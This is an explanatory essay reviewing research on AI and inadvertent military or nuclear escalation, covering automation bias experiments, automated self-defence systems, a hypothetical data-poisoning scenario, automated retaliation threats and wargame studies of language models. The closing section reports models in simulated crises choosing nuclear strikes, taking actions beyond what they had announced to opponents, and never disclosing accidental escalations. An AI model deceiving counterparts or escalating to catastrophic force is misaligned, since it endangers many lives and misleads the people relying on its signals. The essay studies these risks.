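The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, not a president with military advisers. It also tested how people value lives rather than what they believe about an enemy. It bears on misperception only in Jervis's broader sense, but it matters for any software that draws up a list of options. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, reports that many people choose not to launch when the list of options includes not launching, but that most choose some form of retaliation when it does not. A decision-support system could therefore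 push Belmar's leader towards war by leaving out the option of calling Orsia's foreign minister, even if its figures were correct.

Slovic and Lin also imagine AI correctly detecting that an adversary's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official misreading this as a threat. The error is the official's, but faster detection gives officials more chances to make it and less time to reconsider.

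### People make these mistakes too

Governments have misread adversaries without help from software. American officials dismissed the risk of Chinese intervention in Korea, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it did not have, relying on assessments that human analysts had written. The strategist Peter W. Singer argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that people remain the more immediate danger. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that even in the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot worked under direct human supervision.

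This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI would bring misperception into an otherwise sound process. But it does not show whether AI would make misperception more or less common, and AI might well correct some human biases.

A government could test whether AI leads its analysts to misread an adversary by giving two groups the same incoming reports for a year and allowing only one group to use AI. Both groups would estimate the probability of events that happen often enough to score, such as missile tests, troop call-ups and large exercises. AI would appear to worsen analysts' judgment if the group with AI gave high probabilities to events that never happened, or low probabilities to events that did, more often than the other group. The government would need to score tense weeks separately, because good results in quiet months could hide poor ones in a crisis.

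AI tools that are more accurate than human analysts can still make unanimous mistakes more often. If three analysts are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. If they are replaced by three tools built on the same model, which is wrong only 5 per cent of the time but gives all three tools the same error, the tools will be wrong together once in 20 cases. Each tool is wrong half as often as each analyst, but unanimous mistakes are 50 times as common, and those are the mistakes a leader is most likely to act on.

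It would also help to know how many errors reviewers catch. One of CNN's sources mentioned similar mistakes, but it is hard to judge their significance without knowing how many reports analysts wrote with AI and how often reports written without it were just as wrong. No government is known to have published those figures.

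## Do officials and officers defer to AI advice?

A wrong answer from an AI system does harm only if somebody acts on it, as American forces nearly did with the false report about the Chinese ship. Since 2022, researchers have published at least eight experiments on how soldiers, security experts and members of the public respond to military AI, though none tested a head of government. Participants showed less blind deference than many scholars had feared, at least among those who could check the advice themselves.

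### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is undue deference to a computer. It can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than a person's.

Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion reliably favours peace. Suppose Belmar's software predicts that Orsia is about to attack. If the prediction is wrong, automation bias could lead Belmar into a needless war. If it is right, algorithm aversion could leave Belmar's fleet exposed in harbour. If the software instead predicts no attack, a leader who defers to it may miss a real one, and a leader who distrusts it may strike an enemy that was not going to attack.

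Armed forces have sometimes trusted automated systems too much and sometimes too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The batteries' automated identification system failed, and their crews habitually relied on its automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of the opposite mistake from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

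Researchers have to give people wrong advice to detect automation bias and correct advice to detect algorithm aversion. They also have to give some people the same advice from a human to show that people are reacting to the machine and not just to the advice. Few of the experiments do all three, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

### Reluctance to act on a machine's word

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports the experiments closest to a decision about war, in which American national security experts answered questions about crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This could be algorithm aversion or good sense, since an expert in 2022 had reason to think human analysts more reliable. The same reluctance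 would lead Belmar's leader to discount the navy's 70 per cent figure, which would keep the peace if Orsia was bluffing, but Belmar could lose its fleet if Orsia was not.

The experts were also more willing to retaliate for a fatal accident when it involved a rival's AI, the result that Chivvis and Kavanagh cited. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that security practitioners are less willing to forgive machines than people for similar mistakes. A government might therefore hesitate to act on its own system's warning but retaliate forcefully when a rival's drone malfunctions. A rival that blamed its software to ease tensions could increase them.

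Israeli military personnel showed a similar reluctance in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI for Military Support* that the team built a replica of a real system that supports targeting decisions and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying heavily on a single study.

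The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. That is an improvement only if the system's recommendations are good, because explanations can also lead people to drop justified doubts.

These results seem to conflict with early press reports from Gaza that Israeli officers approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They add that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than they should, errors will follow even if no operator is biased. An officer who distrusts an algorithm can still approve its recommendations under orders.

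### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn gave a much simpler task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time.

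How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate rose from 20 per cent among those with the least background to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The idea is plausible, but the fall is estimated from relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

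People also responded to what they read about the adviser's record. If the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", they changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human. If the adviser was still in training, they changed them more often when it came from the algorithm, apparently because many people expect an algorithm at that stage to do better than a person.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier trials, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages seem to be shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice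 was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the comparison group an 18.2 per cent chance.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets rightly paid attention to testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made little difference to them. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

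But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in between.

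Their result on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials (229 of 516) and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. But 516 is about the number of all the easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them. The advice would have been correct in roughly 258 of those rounds, which would mean that cadets rejected it 89 per cent of the time. More likely, most of them already had the right answer and saw no reason to change it. The result on wrong advice is safer, because a cadet counted as misled only after switching to a wrong answer.

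### When people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their main experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second each. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent. In a further experiment with on-screen robots, participants also reversed their answers in most cases.

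By contrast, labels like those of object-recognition software made no statistically significant difference to how well Australian officer cadets decided whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed the cadets short films of a stranger approaching or passing friendly soldiers. Some films carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong. In one set of films, the cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, a mistake that an accurate label should help prevent. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

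Both groups knew the AI could be wrong, so a warning does not explain the difference. Military training might explain it, since Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers. The task is probably more important, because the Australian cadets could watch the stranger for up to 20 seconds and rely on what they saw, while people in the drone simulation had to remember a picture they had seen only briefly. Confidence also mattered within the simulation. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

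Giving way was also more reasonable than it looks. If someone is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is just as accurate, then when they disagree, each seems equally likely to be right. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot's advice was any guide to the right answer, and they couldn't discover this because nobody told them which of their own answers were correct. Belmar's leader would be in a similar position when judging whether Orsia meant to invade, because the evidence would be ambiguous and there would be no way to check the advice until it was too late.

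The robot also influenced participants when it agreed with them. Those who kept their answer became 16 per cent more confident on average, although the robot's agreement carried no information. A leader who has already decided to attack might be reassured in the same way by a model with no useful information about the enemy.

### What officers say and what cadets do

Senior officers' trust in military AI depends on the harm it causes and how it is controlled. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These colleges educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary military technologies that used AI and had randomly varied features. On a scale from zero to one, trust was 0.31 lower when a technology caused the most civilian deaths in the survey than when it caused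 the fewest. Trust was 0.11 higher with the greatest precision than with moderate precision, and 0.09 higher with international regulation than with none. It was 0.09 lower when the technology was fully autonomous than when people shared control. The officers also trusted AI slightly more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes.

These officers' trust in AI did not clearly depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology, although rivalry may push governments to buy AI.

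The officers in Lushenko's survey read about "a large war involving the United States", already under way, in which the Army used a new technology. They were judging equipment with known results, not a forecast of what an enemy would do next. Lushenko still presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, arguing that senior officers apply much the same standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who doubts this could repeat the survey with questions about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the survey provides little evidence about whether a general would believe a machine's warning of an attack.

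People's stated trust in AI may also be a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who worked with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war, and the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths. About half of each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person), even though one cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others made similar comments. With groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

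The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original answer. The advice to protect civilians always came second, so the cadets may have been following the last advice they heard or returning to what they had believed all along. No group reconsidered the question without advice, so we can't tell whether some would have changed their minds anyway. If the order does matter, Belmar's leader could be swayed by who advises her last as well as by whether the adviser is a machine.

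### From a screen to a cabinet

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public partly by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House". The same reasoning makes their results weak evidence about a cabinet. An aircraft is either friendly or not, so a researcher can mark the answer right or wrong. But Orsia's leaders may not have decided whether to invade, so nobody could be certain that a 70 per cent estimate of invasion was wrong. Ministers also have colleagues to argue with, usually have more than ten seconds, and are accountable for the result.

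Carnegie Endowment researchers expect that leaders in a crisis would probably be reluctant to let an AI assistant make the final decision. That seems right, but a leader can make the final decision and still accept the assistant's account of what the enemy is doing.

Confidence may also matter. In the aircraft task, people who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Heads of government are usually confident, so they may resist AI advice that contradicts their views. If they also react to agreement as people did in the drone simulation, advice that matches their views could be more dangerous. No experiment has tested either possibility on leaders.

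Most of the experiments gave people only a few minutes with an unfamiliar system, and several took place before today's much more capable models existed. Long experience could change how people respond. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cabinet would have good reason to trust a system that had been right for three years, but would be less prepared for it to be wrong.

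The experiments also told participants when they were dealing with AI, which governments may not do for their leaders. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship saw what looked like an ordinary intelligence document. Algorithm aversion can only protect people if they know an algorithm was involved. Belmar's leader could distrust machines completely and still believe the 70 per cent figure because she heard it from an admiral.

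## Could automated responses start a war before leaders decide?

An automated self-defence system responds without first giving anyone advice to defer to or distrust, so leaders may learn of the response only after it has happened. No war is publicly known to have begun this way, so the argument that one could rests on hypothetical scenarios, a wargame and simple reasoning about how two such systems would interact.

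### What people do with a pause

An officer who has to authorise a response has at least a few moments to think. She can check the alarm against another sensor, call a superior, contact the other side, or notice that something is odd, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when Soviet satellites reported only five missiles. She can also wait, which is sometimes enough to show that an apparent attack is a false alarm.

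When a government automates its response, people still decide what that response will be, but they decide earlier. A year before the blockade, Belmar's navy might set rules for what its underwater drones should count as an attack and how they may respond. The people writing those rules can't know which vessel will approach, who will have sent it, or whether the two foreign ministers will be talking to each other at the time.

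The danger is greater if the system is allowed to fire at the source of an attack, not only at incoming weapons. It then hits another state's ship or base, and that state may claim a right to defend itself.

### Two systems on a ladder

Suppose Belmar and Orsia each run an automated system, and the escalation ladder between them has ten steps. Each system responds one step above the step it observes. Orsia's drone takes the first step, Belmar's system responds at the second, and Orsia's responds at the third. If each response takes two seconds, they reach the tenth step after nine responses, or 18 seconds. This happens without either system malfunctioning or either government wanting a war. If each system had instead matched the step it observed, they would have stayed at the first.

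Now suppose a person has to approve each response, with a one-in-five chance of refusing each time. All nine responses would then go ahead only about 13 per cent of the time, even though each person usually approves, because reaching the top requires all nine approvals.

Answering in kind is safe only if both systems observe accurately. If both answer in kind but misread one action in ten as a step higher than it was, they will reach the top after about 90 responses on average, or three minutes. Belmar could counter this on its own by having its system answer one step below what it observes. If Orsia's system still answered in kind, the exchange would then tend to die down despite the misreadings. If Orsia's system answered one step above, the two rules would cancel out, and only accurate observation by both systems would guarantee that the exchange never rose above Orsia's opening move.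 The drawback of Belmar's rule is that Orsia could learn it and open with a serious action.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacting to one another wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Delegating Destruction*. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that defence analysts fear a similar chain reaction between military systems, which they call a "flash war". The stock market recovered, and an exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, but nobody has that power over two rival navies.

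### Three accidents at sea

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, has imagined three accidents involving armed, uncrewed underwater vehicles. A hypothetical country, State A, has built them to stay at sea indefinitely and to fire missiles at the source of any attack or threat of imminent attack.

In the case of the flawed system, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's territorial waters, as international law allows. State A's vehicles classify this as an imminent attack and sink the ships. State A had put the vehicles through its normal tests. The cause may have been poor training data or too much sensitivity to apparent threats, and the developers may never find out which.

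The poisoned system fails because State B secretly corrupted the data that State A used to train it. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship, which is registered in a neighbouring country, State C, and at a naval headquarters on State C's territory. State B knew the vehicles might fire at something harmless but did not necessarily want them to.

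In the competitive case, both states have underwater vehicles, and each has tested its own. State A's vehicles meet State B's just outside State A's territorial waters and move closer to examine them with sonar. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source. State B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink State A's.

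A warning shot works because the person who hears it understands that the shooter chose to miss. State B's vehicles cannot infer this and detect only that something has fired towards them. The exchange escalates from sonar to missiles in only three responses, each of which an officer could defend as a precaution. Nobody dies in this accident, which might make it easier for both governments to stop there, but each would have evidence that the other's vehicles had fired at its own vehicles.

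### How careful must a state be?

Deeks asks what care a state must take to avoid legal responsibility for such an accident. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so on a strict reading any response to an imaginary attack would be unlawful, however careful the state had been.

The law may instead excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that such a factual error might not make a state responsible, and Britain, France, Germany and several others seemed to agree. Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and be objectively reasonable. She calls the law on this question thin, and she found no earlier work on how it applies to autonomous systems.

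She thinks reasonable care by a state deploying such a system includes good training data, realistic tests, protection against hacking and a legal review of the weapon. She would add other requirements, including very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. If governments think this goes beyond reasonable care, she proposes a stricter standard, which she calls "abundance of caution".

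Under the ordinary standard, State A might escape responsibility for sinking the two warships, but only if it could prove that its mistake was reasonable. Under the stricter standard, it would probably be held responsible. In the case of the poisoned system, State A's responsibility depends largely on when State B interfered. If State B corrupted the data before State A's tests, good tests should have revealed the problem. If it interfered afterwards, State A could argue that events were beyond its control. State B might also be responsible for an unlawful use of force against State C if it could foresee that its interference might lead to a missile launch.

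Deeks judges both states more harshly in the competitive case. In her view, jamming is not very threatening, and State A's vehicles could have tried other warnings before they fired. She thinks a clash between autonomous vehicles might have counted as an unforeseeable event in 2015, but so many states now use them that both sides should have expected one.

She hopes that agreeing on these rules in advance would make the victims of an accident respond more predictably. That is plausible for two sunken drones, but less so for a cruise ship. State A would have to contact State C at once and perhaps open its technical records to show that a third country had tampered with its software. State C would be counting its dead, and it would know that a deliberate attacker might tell the same story. Establishing whether State A had tested its vehicles properly could take months, while State C might have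 only hours to decide whether to retaliate.

### What tests can miss

Deeks believes her extra checks would very likely have prevented all three accidents. Assaad and Williams (2026), engineers at the Australian National University, give reasons to doubt this in *Technology and tactics*. They write mainly about decision-support systems, but their argument applies at least as strongly to weapons that act on a system's output without human review.

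They describe three kinds of complexity. Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from the number of connected parts. A system with five components has ten pairs that could affect each other, and one with 50 has 1,225. A fault in one part can spread to others and cause a seemingly unrelated error. Software complexity comes from systems that learn from data and produce statistical outputs, often in ways that people cannot trace. Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale, because AI changes faster than safety rules and draws on data from many places at once.

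Those data can arrive with different delays, so a system may combine readings from several moments into one picture that was never true. A warship at 30 knots covers nearly four kilometres in four minutes. If a system matched a four-minute-old position with a live sonar contact, it could place a ship inside territorial waters that it had already left. An officer might ask how old the position was, but an automated system would check its age only if someone had designed it to.

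Assaad and Williams say that it may be impossible to test a system realistically until people see what it does in a real crisis. Testing is even harder when two rival systems interact. Belmar's engineers can examine their own drones, but they have to guess how Orsia's will behave when they run tests. In Deeks's competitive case, the sinking resulted from a rule in State B's vehicles that State A could not look up.

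They also point out that a machine's purpose and physical abilities limit how unpredictable it can be. An unarmed drone that misclassifies a jammer still cannot sink a ship. Limiting what a system may fire, and at which targets, is therefore a more dependable safeguard than trying to predict everything it might do.

### Signals between different systems

Even systems that worked perfectly could escalate a crisis if their designers had different ideas about what force means. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues this about Russia and the West. Russian doctrine treats "strategic deterrence" as continuous in peace and war. It combines military and non-military measures and can include the use of force. Western governments, in her account, rely more on norms and on economic tools such as sanctions.

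Suppose a Russian system followed this doctrine and treated a small strike as a warning, while a NATO system treated any strike as the start of a war. The crisis would get worse even though each system correctly applied its designers' rules. Zatsepina says her analysis is conceptual and makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces.

The closest thing to a test is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation. The game simulated a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, when they should have based it on safety.

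This was one exploratory exercise, and it predates today's language models. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. RAND lists this among the implications, so it is better read as an informed judgement than as a finding of the wargame, which is how Assaad and Williams cite it.

Other evidence is no stronger. A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, notes that studies disagree about whether automated systems escalate conflicts, and that one report suggesting they probably do was largely conceptual and cited no real cases. The reasoning still deserves attention because governments under pressure may hand control to automated systems even if they would rather not. CNAS (2021), a Washington research organisation, warns that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, leaders could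 lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

### The minutes after a missile warning

A long-range missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine offshore might take 15 or less. If a leader wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, several things have to happen in that time.

To see what AI might change, suppose officers need four minutes to detect and confirm the launch and five to reach the leader and brief her. Once she decides, it takes another eight minutes to verify her order, send it and launch the missiles from their silos. These figures are made up, but the sequence is realistic. Together these stages take 17 minutes, which leaves the leader 13 minutes to decide about the missile from Russia. The submarine's missile arrives in 15 minutes, so she would have no time to decide.

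Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that if AI recognised a launch faster, it could "buy back time" for the leader to think. If it cut this first stage from four minutes to one, the leader would have 16 minutes instead of 13 in the case of the missile from Russia. The extra three minutes would help, provided the faster warning is just as reliable and the leader gets that time to think.

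In the submarine case, the same improvement would give her one minute where she previously had none. That could be worse, because her advisers could then tell her that she must launch now or lose the chance. Without that minute, she has to wait until the warheads land or the alarm proves false.

AI could also leave leaders less time to decide by speeding up conventional war. Horowitz warns that leaders may then fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an attack) or pre-delegation (giving commanders advance permission to fire). Johnson (2023) likewise argues in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that AI tools might seem to give commanders longer to deliberate, but also speed up the fighting they are deliberating about.

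Leaders have much less need to hurry if their state can absorb an attack and still retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani explains that this ability, known as a secure second strike, requires a substantial part of a state's nuclear force to survive anything an adversary does. A leader with missile submarines safely at sea can wait half an hour, or a day, to learn whether an alarm was real.

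Horowitz therefore expects states to take more risks with AI the less confident they are in their second strike. A mistake would then be most dangerous for the leaders with the strongest reason to automate. He doubts that many states will automate fully, because armed forces want reliable weapons and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He sees Russia as a major exception because it has spoken of developing an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.

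### Threats that a computer would carry out

A serious argument for taking the decision away from people is that it could make the threat of retaliation more believable. If Orsia destroyed most of Belmar, Belmar's surviving leaders would gain nothing by destroying Orsia in return, and Orsia might attack, betting that they wouldn't. A machine programmed to retaliate would do so anyway. Johnson traces this idea to Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would start a war automatically under certain conditions. The more automatic the box was, the less reason an enemy would have to test its owner's resolve.

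The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, but a person still had to act. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could use automation for conquest rather than retaliation, by seizing territory and threatening automatic nuclear attack on anyone who intervened.

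*Delegating Destruction* tested such a threat in experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

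Schwartz and Horowitz first surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher than the others did. They were also less willing to defy it, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed British military action, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Still, 42 to 47 per cent of each group supported action. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or how threatening Russia seemed.

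A second survey of about 1,060 adults in February 2024 left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy Russia.

In October 2024 they put both versions to 117 members of the British parliament. The MPs' support for military action was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, but the MPs estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent either way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate when the threat was automated, or may have thought that backing down would then be easier to justify to voters.

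So automation may help a state get its way, but the experiments do not clearly show that it does so by making the threat more believable. In the 2023 survey, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed out, by more than 13 points. That roughly matched the 12-point rise in the perceived danger of defying Putin, so participants had no more reason than before to obey him, unless they thought he would switch the system off once NATO backed down. They became less willing to defy him anyway, perhaps because the situation frightened them more. The MPs did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely.

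Participants in the scenario also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which would be hard to do in a real crisis. Putin could announce an automatic system but secretly keep control of it. If NATO suspected this, the threat would be little more believable than an ordinary one.

To remove that doubt, he would have to give up any means of stopping the launch, even if the system was wrong. If he connected it to a warning system like the one described earlier, which raised a false alarm about once every three years, the first false alarm would trigger a launch.

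## How do language models behave when they play leaders in a crisis?

Engineers can read the prewritten rules that an automatic launch system follows, but a language model has no such list, so researchers have to test it in simulated crises to learn what it would do. In the main studies since 2024, models have played national leaders or advised them. Depending on the study, the same model recommended a nuclear strike almost never or every time.

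Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such studies in 2024, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One model at a time played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 days, and each country chose daily from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on people's ratings of its answers.

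In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that study could be more aggressive than the experts, and that their answers shifted when scenario details changed. None of the later studies described here put people and models through the same crisis.

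### Two nuclear powers and 30 options

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has a cautious president and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta has a larger army, 347 warheads and an unpredictable premier. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal to send and an action to take, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

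The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, and ten involved nuclear weapons in some way. Each action had a numerical value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. All-out conventional war scored 100, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. The models were shown only descriptions of the actions, without these values.

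These values determined who won. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory, roughly in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain ended the game. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. The models did not see the values, but after each turn they saw how much territory had changed hands.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, even just an announcement, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the change was accidental.

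### What deadlines changed

In games between different models, Claude won all six it played without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 lost all four. When the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and Claude won only two of six. GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive with a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances, compared with one of six without a deadline. These counts include both sides when it played itself.

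In one game, two sides competed for rare minerals, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A strike on the last turn is much safer in a game than in a war, because the game ends before anyone can retaliate.

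Deadlines may not fully explain the reversal, because only certain scenarios had them, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the story. In one of those scenarios, the models were warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne does report that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced a deadline, but those rounds do not seem to be among the 21 games.

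The models also misled each other. When Claude took an action low on the escalation ladder, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the ladder, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Opponents could see its recent record but did not adjust.

GPT-5.2 surprised Gemini in another way, perhaps without planning to. For the first 18 turns of a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 had mostly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Orsia's past restraint could similarly mislead Belmar's leader if Orsia suddenly faced a deadline she didn't know about.

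In more than 600 choices, no model picked one of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 6.9 per cent of the time. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruining their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession lost territory against any higher action, so a model trying to win had little reason to choose one.

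Opponents seldom backed down under threat. They de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of 285 conditional threats, and after only 4 of 28 actions (14 per cent) at or above the level of tactical nuclear use.

The result most relevant to inadvertent escalation is that no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so. Some decided to benefit from looking reckless instead. Opposing models treated accidents as deliberate, the mistake Chivvis and Kavanagh expect American officials to make about an adversary's AI.

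### What the 95 and 86 per cent count

The study's most quoted number is 95 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in its headline for signalling, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* use it for nuclear strikes. Payne gives the same number for both. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95 per cent. Each figure works out to 20 of 21 games.

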